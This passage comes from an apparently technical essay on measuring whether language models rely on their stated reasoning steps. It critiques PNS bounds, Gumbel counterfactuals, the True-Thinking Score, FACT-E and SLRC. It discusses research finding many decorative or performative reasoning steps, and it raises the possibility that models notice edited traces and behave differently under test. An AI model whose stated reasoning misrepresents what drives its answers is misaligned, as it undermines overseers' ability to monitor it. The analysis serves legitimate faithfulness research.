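If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a longer right tail, each token is chosen with exactly the probability the model assigns it. To generate a counterfactual, the experimenter changes the text or the model, recalculates the scores and adds the original noise.

Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, also apply the method to text whose sampling noise was not saved. At each position, they draw a plausible total of score plus noise for the token that appeared, and lower totals for all the others. Subtracting the original scores leaves one set of noise that could have produced the text. An overseer could repeat this many times for a finished trace to estimate its PN on the Gumbel-max reading. According to *Gumbel Machine* (2026), Ivi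 Chatzi and colleagues developed a similar method and used it to analyse bias in language models. *Gumbel Machine* itself uses recovered noise to control how closely generated student writing follows a reference text.

An invented example shows how much the sampler matters. The possible answers are A, B and C, with B as the reference. With the step, the model gives A a probability of 0.3 and B 0.7. With the replacement, it gives B and C 0.5 each. A simple sampler lays the answers end to end between 0 and 1, in a fixed order, and picks the one where a single random number lands.

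| Sampler | PNS |
|---|---|
| One shared number, options in the order B, A, C | 0.2 |
| Gumbel-max with shared noise | 0.29 |
| Independent draws | 0.35 |
| One shared number, options in the order A, B, C | 0.5 |

In the order A, B, C, the step gives B for numbers above 0.3, while the replacement gives B for numbers below 0.5. The two successes overlap only between 0.3 and 0.5, so the step decides the outcome for every number above 0.5. Putting B first makes the successes overlap as much as possible, which moves PNS from its highest possible value to its lowest, and nobody could detect the change from the output probabilities. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that two causal models can make the same predictions about every intervention and still define different counterfactuals. They justify their choice mainly by precedent, since psychologists and economists have long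 modelled choices as scores plus noise.

Gumbel-max also has counterfactual stability, which means that if an edit multiplies the observed token's probability by at least as much as another token's, the counterfactual can't switch to that other token. Beckers objects that many other samplers have this property too, and that Gumbel-max adds further preferences nobody has justified. He also questions whether stability should be a general requirement, because someone looking for an explanation often wants small edits that lead to very different outputs.

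For anyone who wants stability, he proposes drawing afresh from only the tokens that stability allows. In the yes-or-no example, half of the runs that succeeded with the step would then fail with the replacement, and all of the runs that failed with the step would have to fail again. The replacement would fail in 0.35 + 0.3 = 65% of runs, when its actual failure rate is 50%. Since the four response types must reproduce the actual rate, no division of runs among them can give 65%.

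### A step the model ignored

Suppose the model ignores a step completely, so every later word has the same probabilities after the step as after its replacement. Suppose also that the model gives the reference answer half the time in both cases, so S1 = S0 = 0.5. If the sampler reuses its random numbers, it produces identical text both times, whatever method it uses to turn numbers into words, so PNS is 0. If the draws are independent, PNS is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and PN is 0.5.

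The arithmetic behind the 0.25 is correct, but the formula counts the effect of redrawing as an effect of the step. If sampling is pure chance, half of the successful runs would have failed if the model had drawn again after the replacement, but half would also have failed if it had drawn again after the original step.

Beckers gives a more extreme example, a variable that is equally likely to take any of 1,000 values whatever the input. On the chance reading, changing the input would almost certainly have changed the value, although the input has no influence on it. Under his rule, the observed answer also stands if nobody edits the prompt, but changing even one irrelevant comma triggers a fresh draw of everything after it.

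This is a serious problem for a reliance score. A step that raises the rate at which the model gives the reference answer from 0 to 20% has a PNS of 0.2 on every reading, because S0 is 0, so with independent draws it scores below the step the model ignored. PN is no better, because with independent draws it equals 1 − S0. If the model succeeds half the time with the replacement, PN is 0.5 whether the original step raises the success rate to 100% or does nothing.

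Subtracting a baseline removes the problem, but it also removes most of the reason for using PNS. Under independence, the harmed share is S0 × (1 − S1), and subtracting it from PNS leaves S1 − S0, the average effect. Watson and Beckers notice a related baseline in medicine. If outcomes are treated as chance, a treatment that does nothing still has a positive probability of "harm", since a patient who fails to recover might have recovered on another draw. They suggest using that probability as a reference point when deciding how much harm to accept.

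Shared random numbers work better when the model ignores the step, but the experimenter has to align them between the two runs. Each draw of Gumbel noise is tied to a token's position in the text. If the replacement is one token longer than the original step, every later token gets the noise that the next token had in the original run, and an ignored step can appear to change the answer. Restarting the position count after the step fixes this. The experimenter also needs access to the sampler, which the providers of most popular commercial models don't give.

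Even with shared noise, small differences grow, because one changed token alters the context for all the tokens after it. Ravfogel and colleagues tested edits to models, not to traces, including one that made GPT2-XL place the Louvre in Rome. They had the original model continue 500 openings from Wikipedia, then regenerated the continuations with the edited model and the same noise. Edits to single facts still changed about 10% to 15% of the text, although the passages were unlikely to concern those facts. When a long derivation follows an edited step, a tiny effect of the step on one word could lead to a different answer.

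Equal rates alone don't show that the model ignored a step, as the bets on heads and tails illustrated. To show that a step had no influence on the later text, the experimenter would need to compare the probabilities of the later tokens as well as the final answers.

### Greedy decoding

The readings agree under greedy decoding, where the model always picks its most probable token. Both rates are then 0 or 1, so S1 × (1 − S0) gives the same result as the classical definition. Beckers proves that his rule of rerunning the model is equivalent to Pearl's account in this case.

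But greedy decoding can exaggerate a small effect or hide a large one. Suppose the model chooses between two one-word answers. If a step raises the probability of the reference answer from 0.49 to 0.51, the greedy answer flips and PNS is 1. If another step raises it from 0.51 to 0.99, the greedy answer stays the same and PNS is 0. Beckers points out that changing the sampling settings effectively creates a different model, so a greedy test doesn't give the PNS of a model that people use with sampling.

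### When some causes are hidden

On the chance reading, calculating the single value of PNS correctly also requires knowing everything else that influences the answer. In the earlier example of traces written in percentages or fractions, independent draws give a PNS of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 after percentages and 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 after fractions, or 0.26 on average. Pooling the traces first would give 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 instead. In general, if for each hidden state b is the chance of the reference answer with the step and c is the chance with the replacement, PNS is the average of b × (1 − c) over all the states.

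If we know nothing about those states, treating the mechanism as random doesn't narrow the range. Watson and Beckers call this inheritance. A deterministic model can reproduce any pattern of outcomes that a random one generates, by assigning each combination of outcomes to its own hidden type. A deterministic model is also a random one whose probabilities are all 0 or 1. The Tian-Pearl bounds therefore hold whether we treat sampling as hidden noise or as chance.

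The advantage of treating sampling as chance is that it allows assumptions a deterministic model can't express. One is a margin condition, which requires the relevant probabilities to be at least ε away from 0 and 1 in every hidden state. For S1 = 0.7 and S0 = 0.5, an ε of 0.1 for both outcomes narrows the range of PNS from 0.2–0.5 to 0.27–0.43. An ε of 0.3 gives exactly 0.35, because the probability that averages to S1 can't exceed 0.7 in any state, so it must equal 0.7 in all of them.

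In a test on census data, Watson and Beckers estimated the effect of education on income and hid age from the analysis. With the correct ε of about 0.122, the width of the range for PNS shrank from 0.161 to 0.030, and the ranges for PN and PS shrank by similar proportions. They warn that this result is optimistic because they recorded age only as above or below 45. A fuller description of people would push some probabilities closer to 0 or 1 and make the correct ε smaller. Setting ε too high can produce a range that excludes the true value.

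The margin condition has another drawback for measuring reliance, because it guarantees a positive PNS to a step the model ignored. It rules out shared random numbers as part of the hidden state, since those would make every outcome certain. With ε at 0.1, the ignored step gets a PNS of at least 0.09.

A weaker form of monotonicity, stochastic monotonicity, avoids this. It requires only that the step does not lower the probability of the reference answer in any hidden state, and it still allows unlucky draws. PNS then lies between 0.2 and 0.39 for the step with rates of 0.7 and 0.5, and between 0 and 0.25 for the ignored step.

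The limit δ on confounding described earlier, which Watson and Beckers call soft exogeneity, matters only when the experimenter can't fix the full text before the step. In simulations with nine populations per condition, using the correct margin reduced the median width of the ranges by about 45%, and using the correct soft-exogeneity limit reduced it by 24% to 32%. All the ranges contained the true values, but the researchers had supplied the correct settings, which an analyst of real data would not know.

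### Dawid's objection

According to Beckers, Philip Dawid, one of the statisticians behind the example of Ann and her medicine, raised a more basic objection in 2000. He argued that causal inference doesn't need counterfactuals, and that Pearl's account of them depends on unwarranted assumptions about the world. Using the four response types means assuming that something about each patient already determines what would happen both with and without treatment. Dawid and Vanessa Didelez later called this "a very strong assumption of determinism". If no such property exists, the types are only a mathematical device, and PNS doesn't describe the patient.

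Pearl replies that data look random because we don't know all the relevant conditions, such as a patient's physiology and history. Beckers accepts this where such conditions exist but denies that they always do, even in a deterministic world. For example, concepts such as "inflation" or "civil war" can have causes and effects, but nobody has settled how they correspond to microscopic facts that would determine every outcome.

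James Robins and Sander Greenland also defended counterfactuals against Dawid, but their version allows for chance. In it, each person has one probability of recovery with treatment and another without it, and the two outcomes are independent once those probabilities are fixed. Dawid had suggested the same independence for cases where the model includes all the relevant background factors. Beckers builds his compromise on this overlap. He keeps counterfactuals, as Pearl wants, and drops the hidden types that Dawid considers unreal.

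Dawid has also questioned whether these quantities are useful. He and Stephen Senn argue that doctors should treat whenever the average effect is positive, because the exact probability of harm can seldom be learned from data. Watson and Beckers answer that an upper limit on that probability may be enough to make a decision. In one of their examples, 49% of patients recover with treatment and 21% without it, and a cautious doctor wants the probability of benefit to be more than three times the probability of harm. The doctor should then treat only if the probability of harm is below 0.14. Based on the trial alone, it could be as high as 0.21, and adding an invented observational study lowers the limit to 0.16. Assuming stochastic monotonicity lowers it to 0.115, so the doctor can treat without knowing the exact figure.

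Part of Dawid's objection does not apply to a language model with saved random numbers, because those numbers determine both outcomes and an experimenter can run both versions. But the numbers may have little to do with what an overseer wants to know. Beckers imagines a sampler that takes its seed from the clock, so that what the model would have written after a different prompt depends on whether it is Tuesday or Wednesday. In the example with answers A, B and C, reordering the options changed PNS from 0.2 to 0.5, although the model's response to the step had not changed. Anyone who reports a single PNS for a sampled answer therefore needs to state how the outcomes were paired, as well as the context and the replacement.

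## What does averaging a necessity effect and a sufficiency effect miss?

A score built only from average effects needs no assumption about how outcomes pair up within a run. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a score, the True-Thinking Score (TTS), which averages a step's effect when the earlier steps are intact and its effect when they are corrupted. Measuring the effect after corrupting the earlier steps identifies some steps that an ordinary edit test would miss, but the average can be the same for steps that matter in very different ways.

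### Two contexts and four texts

A step can contribute to an answer in at least two ways. The answer may depend on the step and the earlier steps together, so that corrupting any one of them changes the answer. Or the step may be a backup that checks or repeats a result the earlier steps already supply. Corrupting a backup changes nothing as long as the earlier steps are intact, so the experimenter has to disable them to detect it. Zhao and colleagues call these the "and" and "or" cases, and argue that earlier tests, which measured only the first, could label a working backup as unfaithful.

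Suppose a shop has 12 boxes of 6 eggs and 5 eggs break. The model writes "12 × 6 = 72" and then "72 − 5 = 67". To score the second step, an experimenter would:

1. Corrupt the step by shifting its numbers by up to 3 in either direction, for example to "74 − 4 = 69".
2. Corrupt the earlier step in the same way, for example to "13 × 4 = 75".
3. Write out the four combinations of intact or corrupted earlier text with the original or corrupted step.
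4. End each text with "The final result is" and read off the model's probability for the reference answer, 67.

With invented probabilities, the results might be:

| Earlier steps | S1 (original step) | S0 (corrupted step) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| Corrupted | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

Zhao and colleagues call the comparison with intact earlier steps the necessity test, and the one with corrupted earlier steps the sufficiency test. The score is half the sum of the two absolute effects:

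TTS = ½ × (|0.60| + |0.20|) = 0.40

They take absolute values because they want to know whether the model used a step, and a step that pushes the model away from the answer was still used. If a step contains no numbers, they delete it instead of corrupting it. Questions about everyday knowledge have little arithmetic to alter, so they had GPT-5 write subtly wrong versions of the steps, such as one in which train stations sell books and periodicals.

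### Mostly low scores

The current version of the paper covers eleven models with 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters. Most steps score close to zero. On MATH, a set of competition problems, more than 30% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6 score 0.005 or less, and Zhao and colleagues call such steps decorative. On AIME, a harder competition, a Qwen-2.5 model's steps average about 0.03, and only 6.4% score above 0.3 and 2.3% above 0.7.

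High and low scores alternate within the same trace, so the researchers reject the idea that a whole trace is either real computation or an after-the-fact story. About 12% of the steps in which Qwen-2.5 seems to check its work score below 0.005, as do about 21% of those in a Nemotron model. In one example, a model finds that the side of an octagon is 4.14 inches, writes "Wait", recalculates it with more decimal places and gets 4.14 again. Every step of the check scores below 0.005. When the researchers corrupted the steps before checks like this one, the model gave a wrong answer even though the check often contained enough information to correct it, which is good evidence that the model wasn't using the check as a backup.

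How many steps count as decorative depends heavily on the task and the test. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) found that when small Qwen3 models had to look up invented facts, their answers depended on roughly three quarters of the stated steps. The study tested this by changing the models' internal activations, the numbers they compute while reading the text. Editing the text instead gave higher estimates of reliance in every condition, so the study recommends treating scores from text edits as upper limits. But the look-up task is much simpler than competition mathematics, where such scores may not be upper limits.

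### Scoring a step before the reasoning is finished

The scores are low partly because of the early exit, in which the experimenter asks for the answer immediately after the step being tested. All four texts therefore lack the later steps, and the "context" in TTS means only the earlier steps.

A model may need two steps equally and be unable to work out either from the question. After the first step, it can't reach the answer whether that step is correct or corrupted, so both effects and the step's TTS are zero. After the second step, it reaches the answer only if both steps are intact, so the necessity effect is 1, the sufficiency effect is 0, and the TTS is 0.5. The first step looks decorative only because the experimenter asked for the answer before the second step.

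When two steps each give the answer on their own, their order has the opposite effect. The second step doesn't exist yet when the experimenter scores the first, so the first decides the answer and scores 1. The second scores 0.5 because it matters only when the first is corrupted. In the finished trace, the model doesn't need either step as long as it has the other.

Zhao and colleagues report that later steps score higher on average, as we would expect from this. The harder the problem, the longer a model has to work before it can reach an answer, and a step written during that time will have a low TTS even if everything after it depends on it. The many low scores on AIME are therefore weaker evidence than Zhao and colleagues take them to be against the view that harder problems make models reason more faithfully.

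Comparing a step with its own corrupted version is still better than watching the model's confidence rise as the trace gets longer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) examined steps where confidence in an answer jumps. When the researchers cut the trace just before the jump and let the model continue, it could often reach the same answer again. The jump marked when the model settled on an answer, which doesn't establish that the step at that point caused it.

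An alternative is to let the model finish its reasoning from each point many times. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) uses these continuations to estimate how promising a partial trace is, and counts a step as consequential if it durably changes that estimate by at least 0.1. With continuations, a step can have an effect through later steps. The model can also notice and repair a corrupted step, which is one reason Zhao and colleagues prefer the early exit.

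### One score for opposite roles

The average causes a separate set of problems, which would remain if the experimenter could test every step at the right moment. Compare the second step in each of the two pairs above:

| Role of the second step | Effect, earlier step intact | Effect, earlier step corrupted | TTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed together with the first | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Duplicates the first | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

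All the probabilities here are 0 or 1, so PN has an exact value. In the context the model actually had, with the first step intact, PN is 1 for the step it needed and 0 for the duplicate. An overseer who finds a mistake in the needed step therefore knows that the answer depended on it, while a mistake in the duplicate made no difference to the answer. Either step can have a TTS of 0.5, and so can a step that moves the probability by 0.5 in both contexts.

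Zhao and colleagues want both roles to count as true thinking, so the tie is partly deliberate. They also plot the two effects separately and find that they differ greatly for many steps. Reporting both numbers instead of their average would preserve that information and require no further measurement. However, both effects are measured only with the earlier steps all intact or all corrupted, so they miss a step that matters only when some are intact and others corrupted, as can happen when any two of three supporting steps are enough.

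The tie affects the paper's search for a direction in the model's internal activations that distinguishes steps the model uses from steps it ignores. Zhao and colleagues averaged the activations for steps with a TTS of at least 0.9, did the same for steps with a TTS of 0, and subtracted one average from the other. A TTS of 0.9 requires both effects to be at least 0.8. This excludes pure examples of the "and" and "or" steps that motivated the score, since neither can exceed 0.5. The remaining high-scoring steps decide the answer whatever came before, and a sentence that states the final result is a likely example.

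Adding the resulting direction to a step's activations changes how the model treats that step. In one test, the researchers chose cases where the model had ignored a corrupted step and answered correctly, then added the direction to make it follow the error. On problems from AMC, an easier competition than AIME, this worked in 55% of cases for Qwen-2.5, against 4% for a random direction. In the reverse test, they chose cases where a corrupted step had led the model to a wrong answer, then subtracted the direction to make it disregard that step. For Qwen-2.5, this restored the correct answer in 56% of cases, against 27% for a random direction.

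For Nemotron, the reverse test succeeded in 55% of cases, but a random direction did nearly as well at 46%. Many of the wrong answers were apparently so unstable that almost any disturbance could correct them. Each rate is also the best among all the model's layers, which inflates the results for every method in the comparison. The first test is more convincing. It supports the modest claim that steps with very high scores and steps with none differ inside the model in a way that affects its answer, but it doesn't show what a score of 0.5 means.

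### What a zero can hide

A step whose two effects are both zero gets a TTS of zero and looks purely decorative. But when the effect is zero or positive, it is only the lower bound on PNS in that context, and the upper bound depends on where S1 and S0 lie:

| S1 | S0 | Effect | Possible PNS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 to 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 |

If the model is already 99% certain of its answer, the step can have made the difference in at most one run in a hundred. If it is 50% certain, an effect of zero could mean that the step changes nothing or that it decides the outcome in half of all runs. Models can become nearly certain when a prompt gives the answer away. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* reports that when a prompt says an expert favours a particular option, most traces contain no consequential step, although the same model usually writes at least one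 without the hint.

How much the wide range matters depends on what the probabilities average over. With an early exit, the whole text is fixed and only the sampling of the answer is random. If the step leaves the probability of every answer unchanged, the model has ignored the step at that point, and the range is wide only because the bounds allow any pairing of outcomes. The wide range is a bigger problem when S1 and S0 come from many different continuations, because the step may have helped some and harmed others.

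The formula takes the absolute value of each effect only after averaging, so positive and negative effects can still cancel. Suppose an experimenter tries many corruptions of the earlier steps, because any single one is arbitrary. After half of them, the tested step raises the probability of the reference answer from 0.2 to 0.8. After the rest, it lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.2. The average probability is 0.5 both with the step (S1) and without it (S0), so the sufficiency effect is zero, even though the step moved the probability by 0.6 every time. Taking the absolute value for each corruption before averaging would give 0.6. Bounding PNS for each half and then averaging the bounds gives a range of 0.3 to 0.5, so the step must have produced the answer in at least 30% of runs.

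As with any splitting of runs, this repair works only when the experimenter can see what separates the two halves.

Taking absolute values also inflates TTS when an experimenter has to count answers because the model's probabilities are not available. Random errors in S1 − S0 are as often negative as positive and tend to cancel, but their absolute values don't. If the model gives the reference answer half the time whatever the step contains, 30 runs of each text will produce an average TTS of about 0.10, twenty times the 0.005 that Zhao and colleagues use to identify decorative steps. They avoid this problem by reading the probabilities directly.

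### Two meanings of sufficiency

The sufficiency test in TTS measures whether a step still affects the answer without the support of the earlier steps. Pearl's PS instead considers the runs that lacked the step and missed the answer, and measures what share of them would have reached the answer with the step. An experimenter can calculate bounds on PS with the earlier steps intact or corrupted.

Even in the same corrupted context, the two numbers can be far apart. Here are two steps with the same effect:

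| S0 | S1 | Effect | PN | PS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.11 to 0.22 | 0.5 to 1 |

In the second row, 20% of runs fail without the step, and adding it raises the success rate by 10 percentage points, so it must fix at least half of those failures. In the first row, all runs fail without the step, and adding it fixes a tenth of them. TTS scores the two steps equally on sufficiency, even though the second is better at repairing failed runs and a successful run is more likely to have needed the first.

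The necessity effect differs from PN for the same reason, because PN is calculated from only the successful runs and the effect from all of them. Averaging the two effects therefore doesn't average PN and PS, and a plain average of PN and PS wouldn't give PNS either. PNS is the sum of PN weighted by how often the step and the answer occur together and PS weighted by how often both are absent, with everything measured in one context.

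### The case for TTS as a probe

Zhao and colleagues describe their score as an approximate probe for finding representative examples of steps that models use and steps they ignore, and they accept that it may miss some causal pathways. When they deleted the lowest-scoring half of each trace, the models' performance largely held up, which gives the probe some practical support.

An average works well for pruning a trace. If two steps supply the same intermediate result, a score based only on necessity in the finished trace gives both of them zero, and someone pruning by that score could delete both and lose the result. TTS gives each step a substantial score, so both stay in the trace. Pruning also doesn't require knowing whether a step scores 0.5 because the model needs it or because it is a backup, since both kinds are worth keeping.

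The second context also improved steering. In the two steering tests on MATH, the success rates were 10% and 42% when the direction was based only on effects measured with the earlier steps intact, and 38% and 63% when it was based on the full score.

Pruning is weaker evidence that models ignored the deleted steps while reasoning, because a later sentence may already contain the result of the deleted one, as with the 24% in the Huhulian problem.

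Zhao and colleagues also trained Nemotron3-Nano-30B on its own pruned traces. Its reasoning became 66% shorter, and it performed about as well. This goes further, because the model now has to reach its answers without writing out the missing steps, although it may have learned to do some of that work internally.

### Multiplying the parts

*FACT-E* (Sun, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) multiplies two scores instead of averaging them, to choose the best of several traces for the same question. For the first score, they split a trace at some point and have a model write an alternative continuation with a deliberate error, such as a wrong operation or a contradiction. A model then compares the two continuations, and the score is the share of comparisons that the original wins. For the second, they ask the model several times whether the trace leads to the correct answer, and average its confidence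 when it says yes.

A product is low if either factor is low, which makes sense when a good trace must meet both requirements. One chain in the paper correctly concludes that 1 raised to an enormous power is 1, but it scores about 0.6 because it includes an irrelevant remark about raising numbers to the power of 0. Another chain uses the wrong side of a triangle, reaches a wrong answer and scores 0.

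GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 54.1% on MATH-500 with traces chosen this way, compared with 52.2% with an ordinary chain of thought. Using the selected traces as worked examples in the prompt had a larger benefit, raising the same model's accuracy on a set of commonsense questions from 49.6% to 63.4%.

FACT-E calls its first score faithfulness, but the score doesn't measure whether the model relied on its stated reasoning. It depends on a judge's assessment of that reasoning, with no test of whether changing a step changes the answer. A model could therefore settle on an answer internally, write a flawless derivation it never used, and get the highest score.

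Multiplying the two effects in TTS would not solve the problem of opposite roles either. A step that works only together with another step has a necessity effect of 1 and a sufficiency effect of 0, while a duplicate step has 0 and 1. Both products are zero, so the score would miss every pure example of the two roles it was designed to detect.

### Counting sufficiency against a step

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, also multiply, but they treat sufficiency as a bad sign. Their Step-Level Reasoning Capacity (SLRC) starts with two proportions. Necessity is the share of steps whose removal changes the answer, and sufficiency is the share of steps that recover the answer when shown alone. Then:

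SLRC = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

Suppose a trace has six steps. If two of them change the answer when removed and one recovers it alone, SLRC is 0.33 × 0.83, or 0.28, where 0.83 is the share of steps that don't recover the answer alone. The test needs only the model's answers, so Basu and Chakraborty could apply it to 16 models, including commercial ones whose internal probabilities they couldn't see. When classifying film reviews as positive or negative, OpenAI's o4-mini had a necessity of 88.3% and a sufficiency of 1.6%, giving an SLRC of 0.87. GPT-5.4 had a necessity of 0.1% and a sufficiency of 98.2%, giving an SLRC of almost zero, and they call its reasoning decorative.

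The sufficiency figure lacks a comparison because the researchers measure S1 without subtracting S0. They show the model the review along with each single step, so a model that can classify the review by reading it will give the right answer whatever the step contains, and every step will count as sufficient. The 98.2% may therefore reflect only GPT-5.4's ability to recognise a negative review. TTS subtracts S0, so it would give such steps no credit.

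Basu and Chakraborty prove that their necessity figure equals the average absolute effect of removing a step if the model always gives the same answer to the same text. The proof is correct, because each effect can then be only 0 or 1. But it supports only the necessity part. It doesn't give the product a causal meaning or explain why a step that would be enough on its own should lower the score.

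The figures also depend on how a program reads the answers. An early version of the researchers' code looked for news categories in a fixed order and often picked up words mentioned in passing. Correcting it lowered the measured necessity for Claude Opus on news classification from 73% to 3.5%.

### The redundancy bound

Basu and Chakraborty recognise that a model with several working routes to an answer would look decorative under their test, because removing a step from one route leaves the others. They try to rule this out with what they call a redundancy bound. If a trace contains k independent routes, each enough by itself, removing one step can disrupt at most 1/k of them. They conclude that necessity can't exceed 1/k, and rearrange this to get:

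k ≤ 1 / necessity

GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.1% then gives an upper limit of 1,000 routes, so two routes would satisfy the formula. The paper instead treats 1,000 as a minimum and rejects redundancy as an explanation, since it would be absurd to have that many routes for deciding whether a film review is positive.

A trace with one full backup shows the other difficulty. Suppose the model solves the egg problem twice:

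1. 12 × 6 = 72.
2. 72 − 5 = 67.
3. Check: losing 5 eggs leaves 11 full boxes and 1 egg.
4. 11 × 6 + 1 = 67.

Removing any one line leaves a complete solution, so the answer stays at 67 and necessity is exactly zero. Here k is 2, and the bound permits a necessity of up to 50%. The bound is so loose because disrupting half of the routes doesn't change the answer as long as one complete route survives and the model can follow it.

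A necessity of 0.1% therefore requires only that 999 of every 1,000 steps have one backup each. In the film review test, that backup needn't be in the trace, because the prompt includes the review. The paper makes the same mistake when it takes MiniMax-M2.5's necessity of 37% to indicate about three routes. With three complete routes, necessity would be zero. GPT-5.4 may not have used its written steps, but the bound can't prove that.

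One of the paper's results looks like large-scale redundancy. On school mathematics problems, Kimi-K2.5 was right 96% of the time with a trace and 2% without one, yet removing a single step changed its answer only 1.4% of the time. Taken at face value, these results mean that the model depended on the trace as a whole but on almost none of its individual steps. The 2% is doubtful, however, because the same model scored 3% without a trace on film reviews, where guessing would be right about half the time. Basu and Chakraborty tried three direct prompts to rule out a formatting problem, but a score so far below chance suggests that the model was failing to produce a readable answer.

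They also propose using single-step necessity to train models. The program deletes a step at random, rewards the model if its answer changes and penalises it if the answer stays the same. Small trials used 200 problems and a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Under this rule, the four-line solution to the egg problem would earn a penalty whichever line the program deleted, while the first two lines alone could earn a reward, so a model could learn to stop checking its work.

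## What should a step be replaced with when its influence is tested?

Deleting a step and changing a number in it are different tests, and they can give the same step very different scores. Suppose a model has to work out what 4 shirts at £12 and 3 hats at £9 cost, and writes:

1. Shirts: 4 × 12 = 48.
2. Hats: 3 × 9 = 27.

It then answers £75. Suppose it gives that answer in every run that contains line 1, in 95% of runs if an experimenter deletes line 1, and in 80% if the experimenter changes 48 to 46. In each case, the model itself writes everything after line 1. Since S1 is 1, PN is exactly 1 − S0, which is 0.05 when the alternative is deletion and 0.2 when it is the change to 46. The PN of line 1 therefore depends on which alternative it is compared with.

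### Six replacements

| Replacement | Line 1 becomes | What a changed answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | nothing | The model needed something in that place |
| Small numeric error | 4 × 12 = 46 | The model took the number from the line |
| Paraphrase | Four shirts at £12 come to £48 | The wording mattered |
| Filler | dots or unrelated text | Extra space alone was not enough |
| Contrary reasoning | an argument that the total is £63 | An opposing argument can redirect the model |
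| Newly sampled step | Start with the hats: 3 × 9 = 27 | Writing this step rather than a likely alternative mattered |

Deleting the step is easiest, but the rest of the trace often contains the same information. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) describes experiments that removed, blanked out or paraphrased one step and left the others intact. Even when the step was important, models could recover the right answer from the other steps. If the model rewrites the later steps, it may also write the deleted step again.

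Filler, like the rows of dots described earlier, tests whether the extra computing time alone helps, but it can also distract the model. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) tested nine open models by editing their reasoning traces in various ways and having them continue. Replacing one step with a random Wikipedia paragraph made every model's traces more than 50% longer on average. One model wrote "Wait, hold on" and that the paragraph was about slavery and the Civil War, then returned to its arithmetic problem.

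### When the model corrects the error

Introducing a small numeric error seems to be a fairer test, because it leaves the step's length and almost all of its wording unchanged. Zhao and colleagues do this for most steps in the True-Thinking Score. However, the model may notice the error and correct it.

Von Recum and colleagues used 600 competition mathematics problems, and further sets in science and logic, to test how models respond to edits in their reasoning. They edited each trace at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and had the model finish it eight times from each edit. Most models still reached the right answer in a majority of the eight attempts on nearly every problem, including after a wrong step or an invented mathematical fact. The two strongest models kept more than 99% accuracy after five wrong steps separated by some of the model's own reasoning.

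The models were clearly processing the edited text. In unedited traces, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt about the preceding reasoning. That share rose sharply after most kinds of edit and returned to normal within about five sentences.

If a model is run 100 times on the shirt problem with 46 in line 1, it might point out the mistake and restore 48 in 70 runs, add 46 and 27 to get 73 in 20, and reach 75 without comment in the other 10. S0 is then 0.8 and PN is 0.2. A second model that ignored line 1 in 80 runs and copied it in 20 would get the same PN, although the first model read the line in at least 90 runs.

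The PN of 0.2 correctly describes how often this error would have changed the result, but it doesn't show that the model ignored the line. As in the Huhulian problem, a model that can correct a wrong figure may still have used the right one in its original run.

Recovery also makes comparisons between models misleading. Von Recum and colleagues found that larger models generally recover better, so a necessity score can fall as models improve, even if they use their traces as much as before. The reported recovery rates are probably higher than they would be on harder problems, because the researchers kept only problems that every model had already solved.

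An experimenter can detect some of this by reading the text after the edit as well as the final answer, and reporting how often the model flags the edited step as wrong. Asking for the answer immediately after the edit prevents a written correction but has the drawbacks of the early exit described above.

A model might also notice that someone has altered its trace and behave differently because it suspects a test. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) warned four open models that their traces might have been altered and asked whether they had been. The models did only modestly better than guessing, and often not significantly better, even when the second half of the trace was missing. When told that one step had been deleted or paraphrased, the models located the change only a few percent of the time on a set of general academic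 questions. They located an irrelevant inserted step in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases.

These results are compatible with frequent self-correction, since a model can correct "4 × 12 = 46" without detecting that the step was edited. Napa and colleagues suspect that the leading commercial models would be the best at detecting edits, but could not test them because the providers don't let users edit the trace.

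### Keeping or rewriting the later steps

The experimenter also has to decide what happens to the text after the edit. In the runs above, the model wrote line 2 and everything after it afresh. If the experimenter instead keeps the original line 2 and asks for the answer at once, the model has no room to correct line 1 in writing and will probably add 46 and 27. Suppose it still answers 75 in only 10% of runs:

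| Text after line 1 | S1 | S0 | Average effect | PN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Rewritten | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Keeping the later text measures the direct effect, the influence of line 1 that doesn't pass through later steps. Rewriting it measures the total effect. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) makes the same distinction for a series of actions by an AI agent. To find the direct effect of one action, it changes that action and fixes every later one to what the agent did in the original run. It credits the idea to Robins and Greenland and its later formal definition to Pearl. The remainder is the mediated effect:

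mediated effect = total effect − direct effect

For line 1, the mediated effect is 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7, because the rewritten text undoes most of the direct effect. In the Huhulian problem, the later steps carried the wrong figure through to the answer, so the total effect (0.6) was larger than the direct effect (0.05) and the mediated effect was +0.55. The direct effect can therefore be larger or smaller than the total effect, so measuring only one of them doesn't give a cautious estimate of the other.

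PN concerns what would have happened without the step, and the model would usually have gone on to write something different. Rewriting the later text is therefore the more natural choice, and *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* does this. Keeping the later text measures the direct effect, which is more useful for finding out whether the model reads a particular line when it answers, but it can leave a contradiction. If the original trace had a third line, "48 + 27 = 75", the edited trace would give two prices for the shirts, and the test would mostly show which one the model uses.

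The same split works for a whole trace. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) divides the effect of a hint in the prompt into a direct part and a part that passes through the reasoning. Some of the effect passed through the reasoning even when the trace never mentioned the hint.

### Newly sampled steps

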